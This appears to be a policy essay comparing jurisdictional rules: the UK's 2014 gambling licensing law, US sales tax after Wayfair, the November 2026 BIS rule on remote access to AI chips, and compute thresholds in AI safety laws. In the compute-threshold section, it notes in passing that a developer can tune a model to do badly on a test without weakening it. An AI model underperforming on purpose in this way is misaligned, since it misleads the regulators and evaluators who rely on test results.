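The Gibraltar Betting and Gaming Association, which represents operators there, challenged the licensing law before it took effect, which delayed the law's start by a month, to November 1, 2014. The association argued that the law was discriminatory and irrational, that it restricted the freedom to provide services under EU treaties more than was justified, and that the government's real motives were economic. It wanted a "passporting" scheme that would let overseas operators keep serving British customers without a separate British licence.

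Mr Justice Green rejected the challenge in the High Court on October 10, 2014. Brick Court Chambers' *Proportionality challenge to new gambling laws rejected* (2014) reports that he called it a "clear cut case". He found that the law had legitimate aims and saw no reason to doubt Parliament's judgement that it would work. The discrimination claim was hard to make because the new test applies in the same way to an operator in Leeds as to one in Gibraltar.

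The association challenged the tax in a separate case, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a different ground. It held that services supplied from Gibraltar to the UK stay within a single member state for this purpose, so the freedom to provide services between states did not apply. By that reasoning, the Gibraltar operators had no EU right to rely on against the licensing law either. Green's ruling that the licensing law was proportionate mattered more for operators in places such as Malta, which is a member state.

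The operators had a better argument about enforcement. Out-Law's *High Court rejects legal challenge against reforms to remote gambling regime* quotes their chief executive, Peter Howitt, as saying that the Commission had "neither the resources, the legal powers, nor the skills" to operate across the globe. In the House of Lords that January, Baroness Howe also said the bill lacked a proper enforcement mechanism, and she proposed amendments to add one (Parallel Parliament, 2014).

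### A decade of results

Most of the market came under British licences. In the year to March 2025, according to the Gambling Commission, licensed online casinos, betting and bingo brought in £7.8 billion of the industry's £16.8 billion gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus their winnings. The total online yield from British customers was only about £2 billion in 2011, but most of the growth since then probably owes more to smartphones than to any statute. The licensed share of the market is a better measure of the 2014 Act's effect. The Straight's *Report says UK illegal gambling market has surged since 2019* gives an estimate from H2 Gambling Capital, an industry consultancy, that 92% of betting is licensed. Before the change, roughly 15% to 20% of online gambling was. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but differences in method could not explain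 so wide a gap.

Many of these firms took out a British licence but kept their offices in Gibraltar. Their customers came under a different regulator, and it is hard to say how much safer this made them. The customers did gain protections that the Commission could not have imposed on unlicensed firms. Every licensed online operator must now honour GamStop, a national scheme that lets gamblers bar themselves from all such sites at once, and must limit stakes on online slot machines.

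Unlicensed sites remain, and nobody has a firm figure for how much people gamble on them. H2 says that stakes with offshore operators rose from about £5 billion in 2019 to £16.6 billion in 2025. Racing Post's *Illegal bookmakers now control nine per cent of UK market* takes its headline figure from another report, but also cites an estimate of 5.3% by the analysts Regulus Partners. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) gives no figure, because people remember their gambling spending badly and many do not know whether the site they use has a licence. The Commission's own data are less alarming. Livesley (2026), in *Illegal gambling*, found no sustained growth in the time people spent on illegal sites over the 21 months to February 2026, and Halvorsen (2026), in *UKGC*, reports new research that puts use of such sites at 1%. Both sets of numbers could be right, since a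 few heavy gamblers can stake a great deal of money.

The incentive to avoid a licence has grown. The committee warned in 2013 that too high a tax would push customers and companies into the black market. In April 2026 the duty on online gaming rose from 21% to 40%, and the government accepted that some customers might move to illegal sites, according to The Redditch Standard's *The UK's Illegal Gambling Problem Is Real*. An unlicensed casino now saves £40 in duty on every £100 it wins, and it can take bets from people who have signed up to GamStop.

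### American sales tax after *Wayfair*

American states long faced a similar rule for sales tax, though judges made it. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state could require a seller to collect sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop, a warehouse or staff. Customers of other sellers still owed an equivalent tax, but few paid it.

In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Court abandoned the physical-presence test by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion cited estimates that the test cost the states between $8 billion and $33 billion a year. He compared two online furniture sellers, one with a small warehouse in South Dakota and the other with a large one just across the border in Nebraska. Under the test, only the first had to collect South Dakota's tax, even if both sold the same sofas to the same customers.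 Massachusetts had tried to stretch the test by counting an app on a customer's phone, or a cookie in a browser, as the seller's physical presence. Kennedy took such efforts as a sign that the test no longer made sense.

South Dakota's law applied to any seller with either more than $100,000 of sales into the state in a year or at least 200 separate transactions. Every state with a general sales tax now has a threshold based on sales, and Missouri was the last to adopt one, in 2023.

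Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, worried about small sellers. More than 10,000 American jurisdictions levy sales taxes, with different rates and definitions, and he noted that Illinois taxed a Snickers bar as candy but treated a Twix as food. He wanted to leave the problem to Congress, where the Senate had passed a bill in 2013 that never became law. His worry was partly justified, because the transaction count meant that someone who sold 200 stickers at $5 each had to register and file returns in South Dakota to hand over $45 of tax. South Dakota dropped the count in 2023, and other states have followed, including Indiana in 2024, Utah in 2025 and Illinois in 2026. States also relieved many small sellers by making marketplaces such as Amazon collect the tax for them.

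Britain's gambling law has no such minimum, so a foreign operator with only a few British customers needs a licence if it knows about them. This rule is easier to defend for casinos than for stickers.

### Finding the customer and reaching the firm

A sofa seller knows where its customers live because it delivers to them. A gambling site has to work this out from internet addresses, bank cards and identity checks, and a customer can disguise their internet address with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. The Commission was already adding 30% to its estimates of illegal traffic to account for VPNs when VPN use jumped in July 2025, as new online safety rules took effect. According to Livesley, figures from the communications regulator Ofcom show that VPN use later settled at about 40% above its earlier level. The words "should know" are a sensible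 answer to this problem because they require an operator to look for signs of British customers without making it guilty whenever a visitor successfully hides their location. Suppliers of AI face the same difficulty when the EU's AI Act covers a foreign developer, or when export controls cover a customer who rents chips in another country's data center.

The government also needs leverage over a firm that has no staff or property in the country. The large Gibraltar operators had well-known brands and wanted to keep advertising in Britain, so a licence was worth its cost. An operator that never wanted to be legal loses nothing by ignoring the Commission. In six months of 2026 the Commission sent 1,005 cease and desist notices and reported 7.8 million illegal gambling web addresses, Halvorsen writes. It now targets payments and assets as well as websites, and since January it has referred more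 than £40 million in suspected criminal funds for freezing, according to *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026).

According to Legal 500 (2025), the additional powers planned for the Commission include ordering internet and payment companies to block illegal operators. Parliament can decide openly how far that power should go, which Congress never did for the US Trade Commission's power over imported files. But these orders work only if the country has legal power over the companies that receive them, so a rule based on where the customer is still depends on banks and internet providers that do business in the country.

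## Export controls on AI chips used from abroad

American export controls on AI chips at first had the same weakness as Britain's gambling law, because they depended on where the machines were. From October 2022 a laboratory in Shanghai needed a US license to get Nvidia's best chips and was unlikely to receive one, but it needed no license to rent the same chips in Malaysia. It could send its code and training data over the internet, run the chips for a couple of months and download the finished model weights. This is *remote access*, the use of chips over a network without possessing them, and it made the laboratory a data-only actor. In November 2026 the US government began to require licenses for large rentals of this kind, but it did not treat the rental itself as an export.

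### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to work out what an item is, where it is going, who will get it and what that person will do with it. BIS gives each type of controlled item a code, such as 3A090 for powerful AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also sorts countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, whose members are under a US arms embargo. The code and the country usually decide whether the exporter needs a license. Even if they don't require one, the exporter may still need one because the buyer is on a government blacklist or the item is for a forbidden use, such as work on nuclear weapons.

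BIS keeps its authority over a chip after the first sale. Sending the chip from Singapore to Thailand is a *reexport*, and a change of user or use within one foreign country is an *in-country transfer*. The regulations also cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology, even if the chips have never been in the United States.

All these rules concern items, but a customer who rents computing time receives only results. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS treated software similarly. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no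 code, license key or controlled technology.

There was a good case for reading "export" narrowly. If every foreign login had counted as an export, an American firm that let overseas customers do their bookkeeping on its computers would have had to screen them all. BIS would also have gained the kind of power over ordinary data traffic that worried Judge O'Malley in ClearCorrect's case. Unlike Congress, which said nothing about airplanes in 1919, BIS had considered cloud computing and deliberately set this limit in writing, though its officials in 2009 can hardly have had AI training in mind.

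### From the parcel to the parent company

BIS announced its controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called them a landmark. The controls defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia soon sold versions with slower links in China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS had put too much weight on link speed and had underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. BIS rewrote the technical test in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

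Under the 2023 rules, exporters have also needed a license since November 17, 2023, to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, wherever the company itself is. The Shanghai laboratory's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not order the chips for its parent unless the exporter had a license. But the laboratory could still rent access to chips from a Malaysian company that had no Chinese parent. This workaround was already known, and CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese company, had rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. *All In*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, characterizes the 2023 package as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service".

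In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license for the most powerful chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions. BIS also moved the headquarters rule for those chips from its old section into the new worldwide requirement. On May 13, 2025, two days before the Diffusion Rule was to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The announcement left exporters unsure whether the government was still enforcing the headquarters rule, which was now part of the Diffusion Rule.

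That doubt lasted a year, until May 31, 2026, when BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters rule had applied throughout and that its promise not to enforce covered only other buyers. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. Data centers did not have to stop using chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) notes that it is unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. Officials had moved the definition into a rule that their successors then dropped, but the definition itself had not become obsolete.

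On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to address chip rentals. According to Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, it would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and transfers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the chip controls had exposed what many people saw as a gap in the agency's powers. The bill still had to pass the Senate, where two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a companion version.

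### The rule of November 2026

Without waiting for that new power, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19 while the public could still comment. The agency said in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

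The main provision is a new section of the regulations, 15 CFR 744.24. A company in Osaka could buy 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and rent 800 of them to the Shanghai laboratory. Japan is a close ally, so the chips' destination would not be a problem.

The seller needs a license if it knows, at the time of the sale, that the chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant amount of compute to Chinese customers. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts, so a server maker cannot protect itself by never asking the Osaka company who its customers are. Britain's gambling law imposes a similar duty on operators who should know that they have British customers.

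A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The Shanghai laboratory's Paris office would therefore count, but an American company's engineers using the chips from Shanghai would not. BIS also expects data centers and exporters to investigate whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

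"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers count together toward that figure if the operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The Osaka company would therefore still need a license if it rented the laboratory 400 chips in Osaka and 400 in a linked center in Tokyo.

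The rule also applies when a data center changes its business. Suppose the Osaka company first rents all its chips to Japanese hospitals, and two years later leases 800 of them to the laboratory. The chips stay in their racks, but the change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the company needs a license even if it had no part in the original export. It also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts.

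Data centers that were already supplying this much compute to Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". Applications get case-by-case review, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security.

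A separate provision now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of having done so. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, but it still needs a license under the new section if it rents too many of them to Chinese customers. The rule also tightens checks on foreign chip factories and formally removes the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

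### How much compute 12,000,000 TPP is

TPP combines how many calculations a chip can do each second with how long the numbers in them are. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number).

The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,840. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,840 gives 757.6, so the Osaka company needs a license when it rents out a 758th chip.

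Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are faster. In the version sold in racks of 72, each chip does about 1,250 trillion steps a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 40,000. The limit is then 300 chips, or just over four racks.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 was the Chinese version of the H100, with slower links but the same TPP, so the cluster had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the new limit. DeepSeek said the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or less than two months on that cluster. On 757 chips, the most that would fit under the limit, it would take about five months. These figures leave out all the experiments before the final run, but a laboratory willing to wait could still train a model like V3 without the company renting it the chips needing a license.

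The limit is much more restrictive for the largest models. At 16 bits, 757 H100s running continuously at top speed would take more than four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The figure therefore does not look arbitrary as a way to slow the most expensive training, though BIS had previously been willing to allow more. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer with no Chinese parent could have imported up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, because BIS thought that amount posed no significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025).

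Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, so it does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A laboratory that rents 800 chips for a weekend is over the limit, but one that rents 700 for three years is not.

### Still a rule about exporting chips

BIS described the new control as a "logical extension" of its existing ones, and in form it is. Renting out computing time does not itself require a license, but exporting, reexporting or transferring a chip does if someone will use it to rent large amounts of computing time to a customer the control targets. BIS has therefore left its old cloud opinions partly in place, and a foreign customer who uses an American company's software over the internet is still not an importer.

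This reading is hard to apply to existing data centers. If the Osaka company bought its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the laboratory ever since, there has been no new shipment or change in use, so it is hard to find an export or transfer for BIS to license. That may be why BIS threatens such companies with the loss of future chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

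An American company that installs chips in Virginia has not exported them, so a rule that depends on exports does not obviously apply if the company rents them to the Shanghai laboratory. The Remote Access Security Act would address this gap more directly. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the bill would bring some foreign remote access to computers in the United States under export control.

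ClearCorrect's case suggests how a court might treat a chip that BIS considers transferred even though it never left its rack. BIS is in a stronger position than the Trade Commission was, because its regulations already defined a change of use as a transfer, while the Commission had no such definition. Judges may never consider the question, because the bar on court review that defeated the states' challenge over gun files also covers most export-control decisions. But a company that the government prosecuted could still argue that it had transferred nothing.

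### What supporters and critics have to go on

Supporters of the rule say renting chips defeats the purpose of the chip controls, since a model trained in Malaysia is as useful to China's military as one trained in Shanghai. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot get chips shipped to them. In its press release, BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to align controls on remote access with those on shipments.

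There is little evidence about how much compute Chinese laboratories have rented. BIS did not quantify it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). British ministers, by contrast, had an estimate of how much online gambling was offshore. Individual cases show that the rentals can be large. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecoms firm had bought for a data center in Jakarta. At 40,000 TPP each, those chips total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the new limit. One case doesn't show how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on chips rented abroad, or therefore how much the rule will slow it.

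Critics worry about harms that are also hard to measure. *AI Export Controls*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, warns that laws restricting remote access would probably limit American innovation as well. Rhodium Group described the 2023 controls as a bet that China could not replace American technology quickly enough, and each further restriction gives Chinese firms another reason to try to replace it.

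There is also a security argument for renting. A chip in Osaka stays in the provider's building, and the provider can keep records and cut off the customer, by choice or under orders. Once a chip is in Shanghai, nobody outside China can switch it off. Yet in January 2026 BIS said it would consider applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. The conditions published in the Federal Register include a cap on sales and a requirement that buyers keep out unauthorized remote users. The laboratory might therefore be allowed to own chips much like those it can no longer rent freely. Washington may have commercial reasons for allowing these sales, but the two policies are hard to reconcile on security grounds.

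### Where the new wording could fail

The start-up behind the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A firm that does this may really have left China or may only have changed its address. A company founded in Singapore with several Chinese investors might have no Chinese parent at all. For its blacklists, BIS had tried a rule based on ownership shares. The Affiliates Rule covered companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*), and has since extended the suspension. A percentage is clearer than a judgement about where a firm's headquarters are, but it also means investors know exactly how much they can own without triggering the rule.

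The laboratory could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies, which would give it 3,500 chips without putting any of the five over the limit. It would struggle to use them all for a single training run, because chips that train one large model together have to exchange data constantly, but it could easily use them for separate experiments or to serve its customers. Counting linked data centers together therefore covers the arrangement best suited to training but not the others. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they supply to Chinese customers. This is sensible legal advice, but it also gives operators a way to stay under the limit.

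Proving knowledge will be hard when the laboratory rents through an intermediary. The rule covers indirect access, but before BIS published it, the technology site Gear Live asked how an operator in Thailand is supposed to know who is behind a Singaporean customer. The recommender exemption makes this worse, because a Chinese social media company may use the same rented chips to rank videos and to train a language model, and the operator usually has no reason to look at what its customers compute. The exemption depends on the type of calculation, which is what the license applicant is least able to check.

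Some operators may not need American chips. BIS claims authority even over some chips that Huawei designs, and in May 2025 it warned that using certain Ascend chips risked breaking US export rules. But an operator abroad that runs Huawei chips and sells to Chinese customers would lose little if cut off from Nvidia's. Commerce has said it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives it some leverage over the governments that host such data centers.

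BIS has also left unclear whether an operator with ten small Chinese customers must add their shares of compute together. It refers in one place to compute for "an entity" with Chinese headquarters and elsewhere to compute for "companies". Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the main points for industry to raise. Comments close on January 19, 2027, and existing data centers need their licenses four weeks later, so many will have to apply before BIS has answered.

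## Training-compute thresholds in AI laws

BIS's limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to how fast a customer's rented chips can run. AI safety laws mostly set their thresholds by the total number of operations used to make a model. That total is the same whether a developer owns its chips, rents them or runs them in Malaysia, so these laws avoid much of the trouble BIS has had with location. But every year developers learn to build equally able models with fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers a shrinking share of the models that worried the legislature, even if nobody tries to avoid it.

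### The lines as they stand

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In exceptional cases, a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its number of users, and can change the threshold without a new statute.

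California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers who train a model above this threshold must publish a report when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test exempts small firms from these heavier duties, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has little revenue.

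New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, uses the same total and, after amendments, the same revenue test. From January 2027 it gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The version the legislature first passed used training spending instead of revenue, and it explicitly covered some models distilled from larger ones. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, compares the three states.

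### Counting to 6 × 10^25

A developer can work out the total from its hardware:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, on 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. The chips spend much of that time waiting for data from one another, so they average 40% of their top speed. The total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold but under California's threshold of 10^26. At an average of 65%, the same chips would have passed 10^26 in those 90 days.

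The other method uses the model's size and the amount of training data, so a developer can apply it before training begins. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads, each weight it uses takes about two operations, plus about four more to work out how the weight should change. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion operations, which is again 6 × 10^25.

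Unlike TPP, neither law weights an operation by the length of the numbers in it. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can run at least twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time, and may therefore report a larger total for a model that is no better.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers first *pretrain* a model on a huge body of text, then improve it by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. The AI Act's Recital 111 counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including the generation of artificial training data. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

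In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest early case for these laws, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They reasoned that many companies fine-tune the same model many times and would have to report again after each change. They also observed that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so leaving it out made little difference.

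That was a fair description of 2024, but developers have since moved much of their effort into reinforcement learning. If the developer in the example used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, its total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The model would be covered under SB 53 but not under Heim and Koessler's count. The legislatures chose better on this point, even though their choice creates more paperwork.

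### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds mostly on the basis of what a regulator can know, and when. Because a large training run costs so much, a developer has to plan its compute in advance, and so can tell a regulator before the model exists that it will exceed the threshold. Testing the finished model's abilities comes too late for a rule about guarding the weights during training. Compute is also a single number, whereas benchmarks measure many different things and soon go out of date. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

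They also thought the measure was hard to cheat. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a test without making it much weaker, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. Training cost also rises with compute. At the prices they assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff and experiments, so a threshold automatically leaves out most small developers.

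More compute tends to lower a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Because each link is loose, Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They concluded that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine more closely, and that closer tests should settle most of the developer's duties. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before it orders a full assessment. On this view, a crude threshold is acceptable as long as the duties it triggers are light or the developer can later shed them.

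### Why the same number buys more each year

Better algorithms do the most to weaken a fixed threshold. Researchers find cleaner data, designs that use only part of the network for each token, and ways of updating the weights that waste fewer steps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the 6 × 10^25 model a year later with about 10^25 operations, roughly the EU's threshold, and after two years with less than 2 × 10^24, far below it. A model that only just crossed California's threshold could be matched at the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

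Heim and Koessler knew about this trend and treated it as ordinary progress rather than evasion, which is true but does not help regulators much. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. A sixfold gain each year is gradual in that it is continuous, but few legislatures revise a definition every 15 months.

Developers also differ in how well they use compute at any one time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* observes that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A compute threshold would have ranked Grok 4 as the model most in need of attention.

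After GPT-4, developers made little progress in scaling up pretraining and instead gave existing models large amounts of reinforcement learning, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. This produced OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were much better at mathematics and programming. A law that counts all training compute includes the operations used for reinforcement learning, but it adds them to the pretraining operations as if an operation of either kind improved a model's abilities by the same amount.

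Training thresholds also leave out the compute that an operator uses for each answer after release. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects regulation to become more diffuse and complex as developers look for gains beyond the "pretraining frontier", its term for the abilities they can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. It recommends more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks that regulators could watch. Distillation also lets a company imitate a leading model "for a fraction of the development time and cost", according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

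### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, outsiders could only estimate how much compute went into most leading models. On December 4, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates had been far too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic added that many of the models used considerably less and that the figure includes compute used for reinforcement learning.

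In early 2025, Anthropic told the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, in a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. The models released since then are far more capable, but most of those released in 2026 were below that threshold.

Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the LessWrong thread that "most" in the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. One model over the 10^26 threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires a public report only for models over the threshold, so a Claude model below it can be among the most capable available and need no report. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, whereas a rival that kept every model just under the threshold could publish nothing and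 comply with the law.

Analysts working from public evidence got Anthropic's compute total wrong for years, which also weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud provider may be able to check a customer's total, but regulators in the EU, the US and the UK rely on developers' own reports and have no obvious way to do better than the analysts did.

### Ten to the twenty-fifth or twenty-sixth

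Anthropic wants Congress to set the threshold for large developers at 10^25 FLOPs of training compute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that this would impose costs that the best-funded laboratories could absorb more easily than smaller firms and independent developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOPs that leading models use.

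Sacks is right that a start-up can pass 10^25 operations if it can raise $7 million for chips, and chips have become cheaper since Heim and Koessler made their estimate. His comparison with the frontier looks weaker because Anthropic disclosed four days later that frontier models had used less than a tenth of his figure. If those are the models Congress worries about, a threshold of 10^26 would not cover them.

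The number of covered models also matters, because someone has to read the reports. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. They projected the industry's total compute, assumed the industry would keep dividing it among large and small models as before, and counted how many models would exceed each threshold. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

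Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would grow from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 at the start of 2030, or to 61 in its cautious scenario.

These forecasts don't directly measure a regulator's workload. Kumar and Manning included models released only in countries such as China, which the EU's law wouldn't cover, and left out companies that modify someone else's model. Both forecasts also start from public estimates of training compute, and Anthropic has now said that the estimates for its models were too high. Fewer models may cross the higher threshold than either forecast predicted, which strengthens the case for the lower one.

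Defenders of a threshold can point out how many developers it exempts. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 exempted more than nine-tenths of them, and nearly all smaller models. Without a threshold, all of these models would have to be tested to determine which ones the law covers. Anthropic's proposal also applies only to large developers, which answers much of Sacks's complaint, provided that Congress defines "large" by something other than compute. A start-up with one 10^25 model would then be exempt, as a small seller is from South Dakota's sales tax.

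### Measuring the model's predictions

If algorithms keep improving, a regulator could measure what training compute achieves instead of how much is used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026) that developers share a measure of how well their pretrained models predict text.

When a pretrained model processes a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. *Pretraining loss* is the average of these losses over text that the model did not see in training, and a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, which in this case is 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally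 likely options.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He expected further transformative abilities as the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, according to the passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). In Heim and Koessler's chain, loss is one step closer to risk than compute is, and it reflects algorithmic progress. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given loss, a compute limit would let developers reach a lower loss than before, which a limit on loss itself would not.

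OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organization METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February. A regulator watching only compute could miss such a change if better methods caused it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports one researcher's concern that the shape of the loss curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it, but doubts it.

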